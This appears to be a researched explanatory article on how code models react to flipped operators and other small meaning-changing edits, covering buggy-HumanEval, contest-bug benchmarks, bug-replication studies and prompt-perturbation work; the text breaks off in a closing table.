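# How Code-Generating Models Respond to Small Changes in Program Meaning, Such as Flipped Operators

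## What is a flipped operator, and what should a code model do with one?

A code model is a language model trained on source code. It writes or continues programs by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, and programmers use it as autocompletion in their editor or as an agent that writes whole files. An operator is a symbol or short word that combines or compares values in a program, such as `+`, `<` or `and`. Flipping an operator means replacing it with its opposite, such as changing `==` (equal to) to `!=` (not equal to), or plus to minus. The edit changes only a character or two, but the program may then do the reverse of what it did before. This makes flips a convenient way to test code models. If a model writes the same thing after the flip as before it, its output probably depended on how the code looked rather than on what the code does.

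### Continuing a program, token by token

A code model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, symbols or runs of spaces. It takes the unfinished code, called the prefix, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one, usually among the likeliest, and adds it to the end. The process repeats with the longer text until some stopping point. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code model Codex, cut the output off where it began a new function or class. The added text is called the completion.

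For a prefix s and a completion made of tokens c₁ to cₘ, the probability of the whole completion is a product:

P(c | s) = P(c₁ | s) × P(c₂ | s, c₁) × … × P(cₘ | s, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the entire prefix, so one changed operator can in principle shift all of them, though whether it does is an empirical question. Training pushes these probabilities towards whatever token came next in real code, which for Codex was 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. The procedure never runs the program, and it can't go back and edit line five because it only adds text at the end.

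### Scoring by tests

Comparing a completion's text with a known solution is a poor way to grade it, because a task can have many correct solutions that share little text. Chen and colleagues found that BLEU, a score of textual overlap, was often higher for wrong programs than for correct ones, so they ran the programs instead. Their benchmark, OpenAI's *HumanEval*, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each has a function header, a docstring (an English description at the top of the function, usually with an example or two), a reference solution and, on average, about eight tests. A test calls the function on some input and compares the output with the right answer. A completion counts as correct only if the finished program passes every test.

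Sampling is random, so the same prefix gives different completions on different tries. The usual score is therefore pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled completions passes all the tests. To estimate it, an evaluator draws n completions, counts the c that pass, and computes

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k completions that contain no passing one. Say that 3 completions out of 100 pass. For k = 1 the fraction is 97/100, and pass@1 is 3%. For k = 10 it simplifies to (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.727, and pass@10 is about 27%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰, gives 26%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is a biased estimate.

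pass@1 is the number to watch for autocompletion, since an editor normally shows one suggestion. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, whose experiment is the central one on flipped operators, sample 100 completions per prefix. They average first within each programming problem and then across problems, because one problem can yield dozens of flipped versions and would otherwise swamp the rest.

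### Mutants, killed and equivalent

Flipped operators come from mutation testing, an older software engineering practice that measures how good a set of tests is by adding small faults to a program and counting how many make a test fail. A mutation is a small edit that follows a fixed rule, and the edited program is a mutant. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, give the example of a comparison changing from `if(x==y)` to `if(x!=y)`. Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, give a boolean example, `a and b` becoming `a or b`, and an arithmetic pair, `a=x+y` and `a=x-y`. They point out that the two arithmetic lines have the same syntax tree, meaning the same grammatical structure, but compute different things.

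The opposite of a comparison is its logical negation, so `<` becomes `>=`, not `>`. For any number, exactly one of `balance < 0` and `balance >= 0` is true, so the flip sends every input down the other branch. Dinh and colleagues flip comparisons and arithmetic operators, skip those with no clear opposite, such as the remainder operator, and leave out `and` and `or`. Swapping `and` with `or` is a milder edit, since `a and b` and `a or b` differ only when exactly one of `a` and `b` is true.

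A test kills a mutant when the original program passes the test and the mutant fails it. To kill the `and`/`or` mutant, a test has to reach the changed line with one value true and the other false, and the difference has to affect the output. If no test does this, the tests may not cover enough cases, or the mutant may be equivalent, meaning that it behaves the same as the original on every input and no test could kill it.

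Equivalent mutants are fairly rare among flipped operators, but they do occur. In early trials, Dinh and colleagues found five flips that still passed all the tests. Some of these programs were still correct, and others were wrong in ways the tests could not detect. One of the five functions, `how_many_times`, counts how often a short string occurs in a longer one. It tries each starting position from 0 up to the length of the long string minus the length of the short one. Changing that minus to a plus makes the loop run past the end of the long string, where the remaining pieces are too short to match, so the count is the same for every input.

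Shu and colleagues cite studies that estimate the share of equivalent mutants at anywhere from 4% to 39%, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. Dinh and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only killed mutants, because a failed test proves that the behaviour changed. This also excludes some harmful flips that weak tests miss.

### Changes to ignore and changes to act on

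A semantics-altering change makes a program behave differently, while a semantics-preserving change affects only how the code looks. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) applies both kinds of change to the same programs. Its semantics-altering changes include replacing `a && b` with `a || b`, replacing `a + b` with `a - b`, and shortening a loop from `range(n)` to `range(n-1)`. Its semantics-preserving changes include renaming the variable `count` to `sum`, adding an empty `else` block, and rewriting `x < 10` as `!(x >= 10)`.

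The expression `x < 10` looks more like its opposite, `x >= 10`, than its equivalent, `!(x >= 10)`. More generally, the meaning-preserving edits in this study tend to be larger, at one or two lines, than the meaning-altering ones, which change a single line. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, and a model that relies on surface similarity will tend to get both kinds of edit wrong.

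So a good code model's output should stay the same when an edit preserves the program's meaning and change when an edit alters it. Robustness research on machine learning has mostly focused on the first requirement by studying adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an input that should make no difference but change the output. Dinh and colleagues describe flipped operators as the dual problem, in which the model is not sensitive enough.

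How the output should change depends on whether the code or a description of it defines correct behavior. Haroon and colleagues give the model a program with no description and ask for tests, so the altered code is the new requirement. In one of their programs, which counts distinct strings, the change to `range(n-1)` makes the loop skip the last input, so a correct test on ten different strings must now expect 9. Dinh and colleagues supply a docstring along with the prefix, and the finished program has to satisfy the docstring. In that setup, the same edit would be a mistake that the model has to work around.

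### A bank balance that drops below zero

A short function from the benchmark, `below_zero`, illustrates this. It takes a list of deposits and withdrawals on an account that starts empty and should return True if the running balance ever drops below zero and False otherwise.

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:     # op is one deposit or withdrawal
        balance += op         # update the running balance
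        if balance < 0:       # overdrawn?
            return True
    return False              # the list ended with no overdraft
```

If we now cut the function off after the `if` line and flip the operator, the prefix ends in `if balance >= 0:`. A model might then write the completion that belonged to the original, with `return True` inside the branch and `return False` after the loop. For `[1, 2]`, two deposits, the function returns True because the balance is 1 after the first, but the correct answer is False because the account was never overdrawn. For `[-5]`, a single withdrawal from an empty account, the function skips the branch and returns False, but the correct answer is True.

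The broken program passes four of the six tests that OpenAI supplies with the function. Three of those four use lists that begin with a deposit and later go into overdraft, so the program returns True at once and happens to be right. The fourth uses the empty list. The program fails only on the two lists whose balance reaches zero without going below it, and a smaller set of tests could easily have lacked both.

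A model's output can also change after the flip and still be wrong. For this same prefix, Dinh and colleagues show a representative completion that adds an `else` branch the original never had, and the finished function still fails. The flipped prefix is not a lost cause, though. This continuation is correct:

```python
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance += op         # unchanged up to here
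        if balance >= 0:      # flipped; the prefix ends on this line
            continue          # fine so far, go to the next operation
        return True           # reached only when balance < 0
    return False
```

`continue` makes Python skip the rest of the loop body and move on to the next item. On `[1, 2]` the function skips twice, leaves the loop and returns False. On `[1, 2, -4, 5]` the balance goes 1, 3, −1, and at −1 the function does not run `continue`, so it returns True. The function agrees with the original on every list.

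This is why Dinh and colleagues speak of a potential bug. If a reference prefix s followed by a completion c satisfies a description h, then a small edit that turns s into s′ is a potential bug when s′ followed by the same c no longer satisfies h. The edited prefix s′ is called the buggy prefix. Because the definition refers to one particular completion, a different completion of s′ may still satisfy h. Their opening example flips a different operator in `below_zero`, turning `balance += op` into `balance -= op`, so that `[1, 2]` again wrongly gives True. If the prefix stops right after that line, a correct completion is still possible, because the variable now holds the balance with its sign reversed and the code can test `balance > 0`.

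### What a good response looks like

A model can compensate for the flipped operator in the code it adds, as `continue` does above, which leaves the programmer's text untouched and gives a correct program. Dinh and colleagues show CodeGen, one of the models they tested, doing this with `continue` after a flip in another function. The result reads a little oddly, and a reviewer may well wonder why the condition is reversed.

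Changing `>=` back to `<` in the prefix gives cleaner code. Dinh and colleagues explicitly allow this, since they do not require the finished program to begin with the buggy prefix. A model that can only append cannot make this change directly, though it could write the whole function again underneath, and Python would use the later definition. In practice, correcting the prefix requires a tool around the model that can edit earlier lines.

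The remaining option is to warn the user that the condition conflicts with the docstring, which gives False as the answer for `[1, 2, 3]`. Dinh and colleagues want editors to do something similar by suggesting a change to the draft instead of blindly continuing it, much as editors already flag spelling mistakes. A warning is also the safest choice when the intention is unclear. If the function had no docstring and a neutral name, `balance >= 0` might be what the programmer meant.

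Test-based scoring gives no credit for that last response, because a completion that points out the flipped operator in a comment but leaves the program broken fails the tests like any other wrong answer. Only compensating for the flip or correcting it can pass. The models in the 2023 study rarely managed either, and a single flip lowered their pass@1 on these problems from between 41% and 55% to about 3% or less.

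## What happens when a model continues code that contains one flipped operator?

Those figures come from an experiment that Dinh and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. They gave code models a problem description and the first lines of a correct solution, with one operator in those lines flipped, and measured how often the finished program passed the tests. They call this task buggy-code completion.

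### Why a prefix alone cannot be buggy

An edit that turns a prefix s into s′ is a potential bug if a completion c satisfies the description h after s but not after s′. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition, but attaches the label to the exact stretch of code where the two prefixes differ.

The definition depends on c and collapses without it. A half-written function returns nothing, so there is no behaviour to compare with the description. Wang and colleagues conclude that only a full program can have a bug. The bank balance function from the previous section shows why this is more than a technicality. Suppose the prefix stops right after the line that updates the balance, and consider two ways of writing that line and two ways of going on:

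| Last line of the prefix | Completion returns True if `balance < 0` | Completion returns True if `balance > 0` |
|---|---|---|
| `balance += op` | correct | wrong |
| `balance -= op` | wrong | correct |

The potential bug is `-=` if the top left program is the reference, and `+=` if the bottom right program is. Both references satisfy the same description, so neither line is wrong in itself. Most programmers would still find `-=` stranger, but the definition of a potential bug doesn't depend on which operator they would expect.

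The benchmark does not check the much stronger claim that no completion works after s′, so its scores do not show that this is true.

### Building buggy-HumanEval

The buggy-HumanEval benchmark starts from the reference solutions in HumanEval. The first step is to parse each solution into a syntax tree, in which every expression and statement is a node. Python's `ast` module, for example, turns `balance < 0` into a node of type Compare, which holds the variable, the operator and the constant. Searching the tree for operators is safer than searching the text, because the minus signs in `-1` and `a - b` belong to different types of node, and a `<` inside a quoted string is just part of the string.

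Dinh and colleagues search for three types of node and replace the operator in each with its opposite:

| Kind of operator | Node type | Flips | Operators left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | BinOp | such as `+` and `-` | `%` (remainder) |
| Assignment | AugAssign | such as `+=` and `-=` | |
| Comparison | Compare | `==` and `!=`, `<` and `>=`, `>` and `<=` | `is`, `is not`, `in`, `not in` |
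| Boolean | BoolOp | none | `and`, `or` |

The last row marks a gap in the benchmark, which provides no evidence on boolean flips because Python stores `and` and `or` in a separate node type that the search never visits. For example, one HumanEval solution adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list using the condition `i % 2 == 0 and lst[i] % 2 == 1`. Of its five operators, only the two `==` signs have a flip in the table. A swapped `and` may not have the same effect as a swapped `==`, because it is a milder edit and may give a model fewer clues.

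The filter then keeps only killed mutants, each with exactly one flipped operator. Dinh and colleagues cut each program after the flipped line and again after each later line, so one flip yields several prefixes of increasing length. They pair each flipped prefix with a version that has the original operator and is cut at the same line.

This produces 1,896 cases from 107 of the 164 problems, but three problems supply 487 of them, more than a quarter. Longer functions produce more cases because, when the operator is on line i of an L-line body, the code can be cut in L − i places that leave the model something to write. If operators appear at a steady rate, the number of cases grows roughly with the square of the function's length. Averaging within each problem first reduces the three problems' combined weight to 3 in 107, or under 3%.

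### The scores

The main comparison covers Salesforce's CodeGen-350M and CodeGen-2B and Meta's InCoder-1B and InCoder-6B, where the number in each name is the parameter count. A further test uses the much larger CodeGen-16B. Each model runs with the reference prefix, with the flipped prefix, and with no prefix, which leaves only the problem description.

The table shows pass@1, in percent, for the models that have results in all three conditions. It includes a second set of results for CodeGen-16B on the same 1,896 cases.

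| Model | Results from | Reference prefix | Flipped prefix | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | Dinh and colleagues | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| CodeGen-16B | Dinh and colleagues | 68.9 | 4.4 | 20.2 |
| CodeGen-16B | Wang and colleagues | 63.4 | 17.5 | 30.4 |

The abstract of the 2023 paper gives the drop in CodeGen-2B's score as "more than 50%", meaning percentage points. The score falls by 51.8 points, which is 94% of its original value. CodeGen-16B has about eight times as many parameters and also loses 94% of its score, so in this experiment size didn't help much.

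The comparison with no prefix is more surprising. According to Wang and colleagues, a prefix clarifies the problem, shows which of many possible solutions the programmer has in mind, and does part of the work. Adding the intact prefix to the description raises CodeGen-2B's score from 9.3% to 54.9%, but adding the prefix with one flipped operator lowers it by about 6 points. The flipped prefix contains almost all of the same information as the intact one, and a programmer could ignore it and do no worse than with the description alone. InCoder-6B shows the same pattern at a lower level, scoring 6.9% from the description alone and 1.0% with the flipped prefix.

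This shows that the flipped code makes the model's output worse, beyond removing the help that the prefix was giving. Losing that help alone would lower the score only to the no-prefix level.

The size of the harm is less certain for the larger models. When CodeGen-16B continues a flipped prefix, it keeps about a fifth of its no-prefix score in the 2023 results and more than half in the 2024 results. StarCoder, a 15.5-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues also ran, keeps just over half, scoring 35.4% from the description and 18.2% after a flip. I expect different sampling settings to explain some of the difference between the 2023 and 2024 results, but they can't easily explain all of it, because CodeGen-16B's 2024 scores are higher in two conditions and lower in the third. The order of the conditions is the same in every pair of results.

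### Where the flip and the cut fall

Dinh and colleagues report that the position of the flip and the position of the cut both affect the score. The bank balance function is short enough to show why they should. It has two operators that the benchmark can flip, and they give five prefixes with something left to write:

| Flipped line | Prefix ends after | Can added lines still make the function correct? |
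|---|---|---|
| `balance -= op` | the flipped line | yes, by testing `balance > 0` |
| `balance -= op` | `if balance < 0:` | yes, with `continue` and then a test of `balance > 0` |
| `balance -= op` | `return True` | no |
| `if balance >= 0:` | the flipped line | yes, with `continue` and then `return True` |
| `if balance >= 0:` | `return True` | no |

The two hopeless prefixes fail for the same reason. On the list `[1, 2]`, the function returns `True` during the first pass through the loop, but the correct answer is `False`. No later code in the function can change this, so the only fix is to define the whole function again below it.

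The unflipped version is easiest to complete at that same late cut, because only `return False` is missing. A later cut can therefore widen the gap between the two scores even for a perfect programmer who may only add lines, since the flipped prefix becomes impossible to complete correctly.

To estimate how many of the 1,896 cases are impossible in this sense, Wang and colleagues drew 100 completions per case from CodeGen-16B and checked whether any passed. A smaller share of flipped prefixes than clean ones had at least one passing completion, which they take as a sign that a correct program often requires rewriting the prefix. The evidence is suggestive, but a correct completion may exist even when this model fails 100 times.

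### What the drop measures

The filter keeps a flip only if the original completion fails after it. This has a consequence for any model that does not react to the flip at all, meaning that it gives every completion the same probability after s′ as after s. Whenever such a model writes the original completion, it fails. It also fails whenever it writes something that behaves the same way from that point on, whatever the variable names or layout. The only completions that can save it are ones that happen to work after either operator, such as this ending for the bank balance function:

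```python
        if balance >= 0:      # flipped; the prefix ends on this line
            pass              # do nothing here
        if balance < 0:       # test again from scratch
            return True
    return False
```

Few programmers would write this after an intact `if balance < 0:`, and a model trained on their code would rarely do so either. A model that doesn't react to the flip at all should therefore score close to zero, however capable it is. The scores of 1% to 4% in the 2023 experiment are about what one would expect from models that mostly continue as if the operator were intact.

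One would also expect these results from models that react to the flipped operator but then get the code wrong, and a prefix that is impossible to complete correctly scores zero in any case. The pass rate alone cannot distinguish these cases, so Dinh and colleagues had to read individual completions to find out how the models failed. The drop in pass rate does measure the practical harm to someone who accepts a suggestion without noticing the flipped operator, since that person ends up with a broken function whichever way the model failed.

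The impossible cases also weaken the comparison with the no-prefix condition. A model that continues a flipped prefix has to keep it, a restriction that doesn't apply when the model starts from the description. Part of the shortfall may come from that restriction and not from a failure to read the code.

An older experiment avoids this problem. In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems, with mistakes such as a loop that runs one step short or a single mistyped character. They placed three of these solutions in front of a different problem and asked Codex to solve that one. The faulty code was in other functions and didn't prevent a correct answer, so any harm it caused had to come from the model. Codex made more mistakes than it did after three correct solutions, despite an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.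 The gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the mistake is in the function that the model has to finish.

The 2023 design also lacks a control that would have been easy to add. None of its three conditions contains a harmless edit of the same size in the same place, such as `0 > balance` for `balance < 0`. If the score held up after that edit, the drop on flipped prefixes would come from the change in meaning, but if it fell, part of that drop would come from the code looking unusual. The reference condition does help avoid rewarding a model that treats every prefix as faulty. Such a model might do well on the flipped prefixes, but it would lose much of the 55% or 69% that an intact prefix makes possible.

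The filter probably distorts the results little, since almost every flip of this kind breaks the program anyway. The choice of material matters more. The programs are short Python functions, each with a clear description and exactly one mistake, which comes from a fixed table rather than a programmer's habits. For this reason, Dinh and colleagues built a second benchmark, buggy-FixEval, from real submissions to programming contests.

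The models tested, CodeGen and InCoder, also date from 2022, and here they only added text after the prefix, although InCoder can also fill in code in the middle of a file. In *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), the newer GPT-4o was asked to adapt code with bugs caused by moving it into a new setting. Its pass@1 was 53.2%, compared with 68.7% without the bugs. That is a much smaller loss than CodeGen and InCoder had, though on a different kind of bug. By October 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol, working as an agent that can edit files, repaired every program with a single bug in *CodeWalk* (2026). Repair is easier in one respect, because the model is told from the start that something is wrong.

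## Does the drop appear with real bugs and with later models?

Real drafts often contain several bugs at once, such as missing quotation marks and forgotten special cases. Dinh and colleagues' second benchmark, Buggy-FixEval, consists of 292 such drafts, which programmers submitted to online contests and later corrected.

### Rejected and accepted contest programs

Contest websites accept a submitted program only if it passes every test. Users whose programs fail usually edit them and try again, so the sites collect many pairs of nearly identical programs by the same person, one wrong and one right. Dinh and colleagues paired each accepted Python program with the last rejected attempt before it, ignoring attempts that crashed or didn't compile. They cut both programs in half and used the first half of the accepted program as the reference prefix and the first half of the rejected one as the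 buggy prefix.

One pair comes from a problem about a made-up language. A noun in this language takes "es" in the plural if it ends in "s", and otherwise takes "s". The rejected program reads:

```python
s = input()
if s[len(s)-1] != s:     # should compare with the letter "s"
    print(s + "s")
else:
    print(s + "es")
```

The programmer left out the quotation marks around the last `s` in the condition, so the program compares the final letter with the whole word. The two differ for any word longer than one letter, so the program prints "buss" for "bus". The model receives only the first two lines, but it can still produce a correct program, for example by writing `pass` under the `if` and then testing the last letter properly.

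Most pairs are less tidy, because people also rename variables and rewrite passages between attempts. Dinh and colleagues kept only the easiest problem of each contest, since models at the time solved few of the harder ones. They also required the two first halves to differ in more than spacing, but by fewer than 20 single-character edits. In a sample of 100 pairs, most differences below that limit were changes in behaviour and not reformatting. This left 492 pairs, which the researchers then read by hand:

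| What they found | Pairs | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted half already solves the whole problem | 26 | removed them |
| The two halves behave the same once variable names match | 33 | removed them |
| The rejected half has no branch, loop or output, so a model can ignore it | 141 | removed them |
| The rejected half prints a wrong answer for some input | 25 | kept them |

Two of these decisions make the benchmark harder than everyday drafts. The 141 pairs in the third row are more than a quarter of the total, and they are the ones where a model could most easily work around the mistake. A model that can only add code cannot solve the 25 pairs in the last row, just as it cannot fix the bank balance function when the cut comes after `return True`.

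The table below gives pass@1 in percent. In the no-prefix condition, the model sees the problem statement and the lines that read the input.

| Model | Results from | Reference prefix | Buggy prefix | No prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | Dinh and colleagues | 27.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| CodeGen-2B | Dinh and colleagues | 37.8 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| InCoder-1B | Dinh and colleagues | 24.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
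| InCoder-6B | Dinh and colleagues | 32.3 | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| CodeGen-16B | Dinh and colleagues | 49.4 | 8.0 | 17.6 |
| CodeGen-16B | Wang and colleagues | 50.2 | 16.4 | 28.2 |
| StarCoder | Wang and colleagues | – | 17.1 | 29.9 |

The four smaller models' scores fall from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3%. As with flipped operators, every model does worse with the buggy prefix than with no prefix. But contest bugs lower scores by a slightly smaller proportion than flips do. CodeGen-2B keeps 11% of its reference score after a contest bug and 6% after a flip, and the other four models in the 2023 study show the same difference.

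The two kinds of bug also seem to lower pass rates in different ways. Dinh and colleagues took the completions that CodeGen-2B had written after each buggy prefix and attached them to the reference prefix instead. With flipped operators, 40.8% of the resulting programs pass, not far below the 54.9% the model reaches when it is given the reference prefix from the start. With contest bugs, only 4.6% pass. If the model had overlooked the contest bugs, the result would have been much closer to 37.8%, its pass rate with the reference prefix, so the buggy prefix must have changed what the model wrote. Some of the failures may come from harmless differences between the two prefixes, since a completion breaks if it uses a variable name that appears only in the buggy one.

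### Two scores for the same model

CodeGen-16B appears twice in the table because Wang and colleagues reran both benchmarks in 2024 as a baseline for their work on fine-tuning. The model scored about twice as high as in 2023 after a contest bug, and about four times as high after a flipped operator (17.5% against 4.4%). Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap, but their paper contains some clues.

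Wang and colleagues probably copied the unaided scores for CodeGen-2B and InCoder-6B and ran only the larger models themselves. Those scores match the 2023 figures to the decimal, and two separate runs with random sampling would almost never agree on so many numbers. This matters when comparing model sizes. Wang and colleagues report 3.1% for CodeGen-2B and 17.5% for CodeGen-16B, while Dinh and colleagues, who ran both models themselves, found almost no benefit from size.

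The sampling settings also differ. Dinh and colleagues ran CodeGen at a temperature of 0.6, while Wang and colleagues used the default settings of the Hugging Face software library, where the temperature is usually 1. A lower temperature makes the sampler favour likely tokens more strongly. At temperature T, the sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one token decides whether the program works, and the model gives the right choice a probability of 10% and the wrong choice 90%. The sampler then picks the right token 10% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only 2.5% of the time at 0.6.

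A fourfold difference of this kind would be enough to explain the gap. It also fits the slightly lower 2024 score after an intact prefix, where the most likely token is usually right and extra randomness causes errors. But a higher temperature would usually lower the score from the description alone too, and that score was higher in 2024, so something else probably also changed between the two runs. Until the other change is identified, a fair reading is that a flip lowers CodeGen-16B's score by somewhere between 72% and 94%.

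StarCoder allows a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues ran both it and CodeGen-16B themselves. It scores less than a point above CodeGen-16B, both after a flip and after a contest bug. They also built two new test sets from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with tests, and injected seven kinds of mistake, including changed operators (this time with `and` and `or`), wrong numbers and missing `break` statements. StarCoder scores 40.5% from the description alone and 14.2% with one mistake in the prefix. A second mistake lowers the score only to 13.8%.

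The newest model in either study, StarCoder, came out in 2023. The operator-flip scores therefore come from models released in 2022 and 2023 and are a poor guide to the models programmers use now. GPT-4o's smaller loss in *Coding in a Bubble?* comes from a different task, and other research on newer models also changes the task.

### Lines that programmers once got wrong

Some researchers test whether a model makes a known mistake itself. They find a line that a programmer wrote wrongly and later fixed, remove that line and everything after it, and let the model write the next line. The remaining code doesn't contain the bug, so these studies measure how often models reproduce bugs but can't show whether a model reacts to a bug that is already there.

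*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex, the model that powered the coding assistant Copilot, on 16,899 Java bugs that programmers had fixed by changing a single statement. The largest version of Codex wrote the known bug 4,452 times and the known fix 2,267 times, and the rest of its output matched neither. For wrong operators the ratio was closer to even, at about 1.09 bugs for every fix. The highest ratios, between 6 and 7.5, came from bugs whose fix added another condition to an `if`. In those cases, Codex tended to write the programmer's original, simpler check.

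The two-to-one ratio applies only to places where a programmer had already made a mistake. Codex learned from public code that contains many such mistakes, possibly including these same files. The ratio is weak evidence of how often Codex made mistakes on ordinary lines.

In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects. For comparison, they paired each bug with a normal line that had the same structure, usually from the same file. A single line can't run alone, so they compared the text of each completion with the buggy line and with the fixed line, each time averaging two measures of string similarity. They counted a completion as matching neither if both averages were below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

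The table gives the percentage of completions in each category. The last column shows how often the model wrote the normal line exactly.

| Model | Exact fix | Exact bug | Closer to fix | Closer to bug | Neither | Exact normal line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.27 | 10.81 | 19.60 | 17.40 | 39.93 | 29.85 |
| GPT-4o | 27.66 | 27.84 | 4.76 | 5.86 | 33.88 | 33.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.92 | 11.90 | 21.25 | 20.70 | 32.23 | 29.85 |

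GPT-4's completion exactly matches the correct text for 12.27% of the bug-prone lines and 29.85% of the normal ones. A correct line written differently doesn't count as a match. Across the seven models, an average of 151 completions match or resemble the fix and 149 match or resemble the bug. The buggy and fixed lines often differ by only a few characters, so a completion that resembles one usually resembles the other too. Models equally likely to write either version would produce a near-even split.

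Guo and colleagues also report that, on average, 44.44% of the models' bugs are identical to the historical bug. Their figures for the individual models average 36.7%, so it is unclear how they arrived at 44.44%. The individual figures range widely, from 15% for Google's Gemma-7B to 82.61% for GPT-4o.

Memorization probably explains much of the GPT-4o figure. Defects4J has been public since 2014, and GPT-4o wrote either the exact bug or the exact fix in more than half of all cases. On ConDefects, a collection of faults from between October 2021 and September 2023 that are less likely to be in the training data, it wrote the exact bug only 6.16% of the time, and exact copies made up about 21% of its bugs. Its completions were still split about evenly, with 28.54% correct and 29.86% buggy.

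DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Guo and colleagues tested it separately because such models are slow for autocompletion. Its results are close to GPT-4's in every column, so the extra reasoning did not noticeably help it avoid known bugs. This evidence covers only one reasoning model, from early 2025, and the scoring again depends on matching text.

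### One changed word in the task description

The English text around the code also affects what a model writes. Jesse and colleagues inserted an automatically generated comment above the missing statement and asked Codex to continue. Comments that another model wrote from the fixed code lowered the ratio of bugs to fixes from 1.96 to 1.03. These comments reveal part of the answer, but even comments written from the buggy code lowered the ratio to about 1.56. A small change to the task description might therefore have the same effect as a flipped operator.

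Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested models from 2025 on 50 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They had Claude Sonnet 4 replace one important word at a time in each problem's description, such as "max" with "min", making up to ten cumulative changes per problem. They then gave the altered problems to GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning.

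The researchers ran every program on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passed presumably solved the old task instead of the changed one. By this measure, 54% of the programs reflected the changed words. The measure is rough because the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems even before any change, and it counts such failures as responses to the change. Some changed words may also leave the right answer the same on the old tests, so a correct program would still pass. The 54% figure also pools the first change with the later ones. By the tenth change, fewer than 30% of programs from most models without extended reasoning still passed.

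The function's name affected which task the models solved. LeetCode's starter code gives each function a descriptive name, and a name like `maxProfit` suggests the old task even if the description now asks for a minimum. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with the neutral `solved`, the share of programs that still passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. With the original name, about 85% of programs passed even after the researchers deleted most of the description. The models seem to have recognised well-known problems from very little text and written the familiar solution.

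A model should follow a changed description, but not a flipped operator in the code. In both cases, a small detail conflicts with a familiar pattern, and these newer models still often followed the pattern.

The reasoning models did not do significantly better than the ordinary versions on the word flips. The difference was only 1.6 percentage points, although Ismailov and Asanova's abstract describes the reasoning models as less sensitive. To save money, they ran these models only with the neutral function name, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning helps a model resist a misleading name.

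Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, looked for the smallest rewording of a task that changes what the model's program does. For each of 900 Java tasks, they generated variants by replacing words with similar ones. They tried the variants closest to the original first and stopped when the model wrote a program that behaved differently. For Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon, that variant differed from the original by about 1.1 words on average, so replacing a single word was nearly always enough.

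This result makes the models sound more fragile than they are, because the method searches for the closest failure and doesn't measure how often an ordinary rewording causes one. Many of the automatic replacements also change the task or turn it into nonsense. In one variant of the instruction to "replace a specified character with another character", "specified character" became "specified protagonist". All four models in the study, including Gemini Pro 1.0, date from 2023 or earlier.

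In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made even smaller changes, replacing one character, three characters or one token in the prompt. They then checked whether the resulting program still worked and was still secure. They tested three open models at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token. Repeated runs on the same prompt had the same outcome in all but 2 of 324 cases, so chance can explain very little of their findings.

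In one example, the prompt asks for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder. Changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" made DeepSeek-Coder leave out the check that keeps files inside that folder. An attacker could then use a specially prepared archive to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. A human reader would take the stray letter for a typo that doesn't change the meaning of the request.

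At most positions in the prompt, only a few of the 18 changes tested affected whether the generated code was secure, and occasionally a change made insecure code secure. Harmful changes were more common than helpful ones, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder. Qwen3-Coder, the newest of the three models, had the smallest drop.

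## Why does a model carry on as if the operator had not changed?

Dinh and colleagues studied how the models failed by reading samples from CodeGen-2B, the best of the four models in their main comparison. They looked at cases where the model completed the original prefix correctly but failed on the flipped one. In most of these, the model wrote the same completion for both prefixes. In the others, the completion changed, but the finished program was still wrong.

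There are three plausible explanations. First, a single changed token may barely alter the probabilities of what follows, so the model writes the usual ending. Second, a model trained to predict text may continue flawed code with more flawed code, because that is what tends to come next in its training data. Third, the model can only add text, so it can't go back and correct the operator, and code that works around an earlier mistake is rare in the finished programs it learned from.

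All three lower the pass rate, and more than one may be at work in the same program. They differ in what they would lead one to expect from other tests:

| Test | Insensitivity | Imitation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the most common completion after the original and the flipped prefix | the same | often different, with new mistakes | different, but still wrong |
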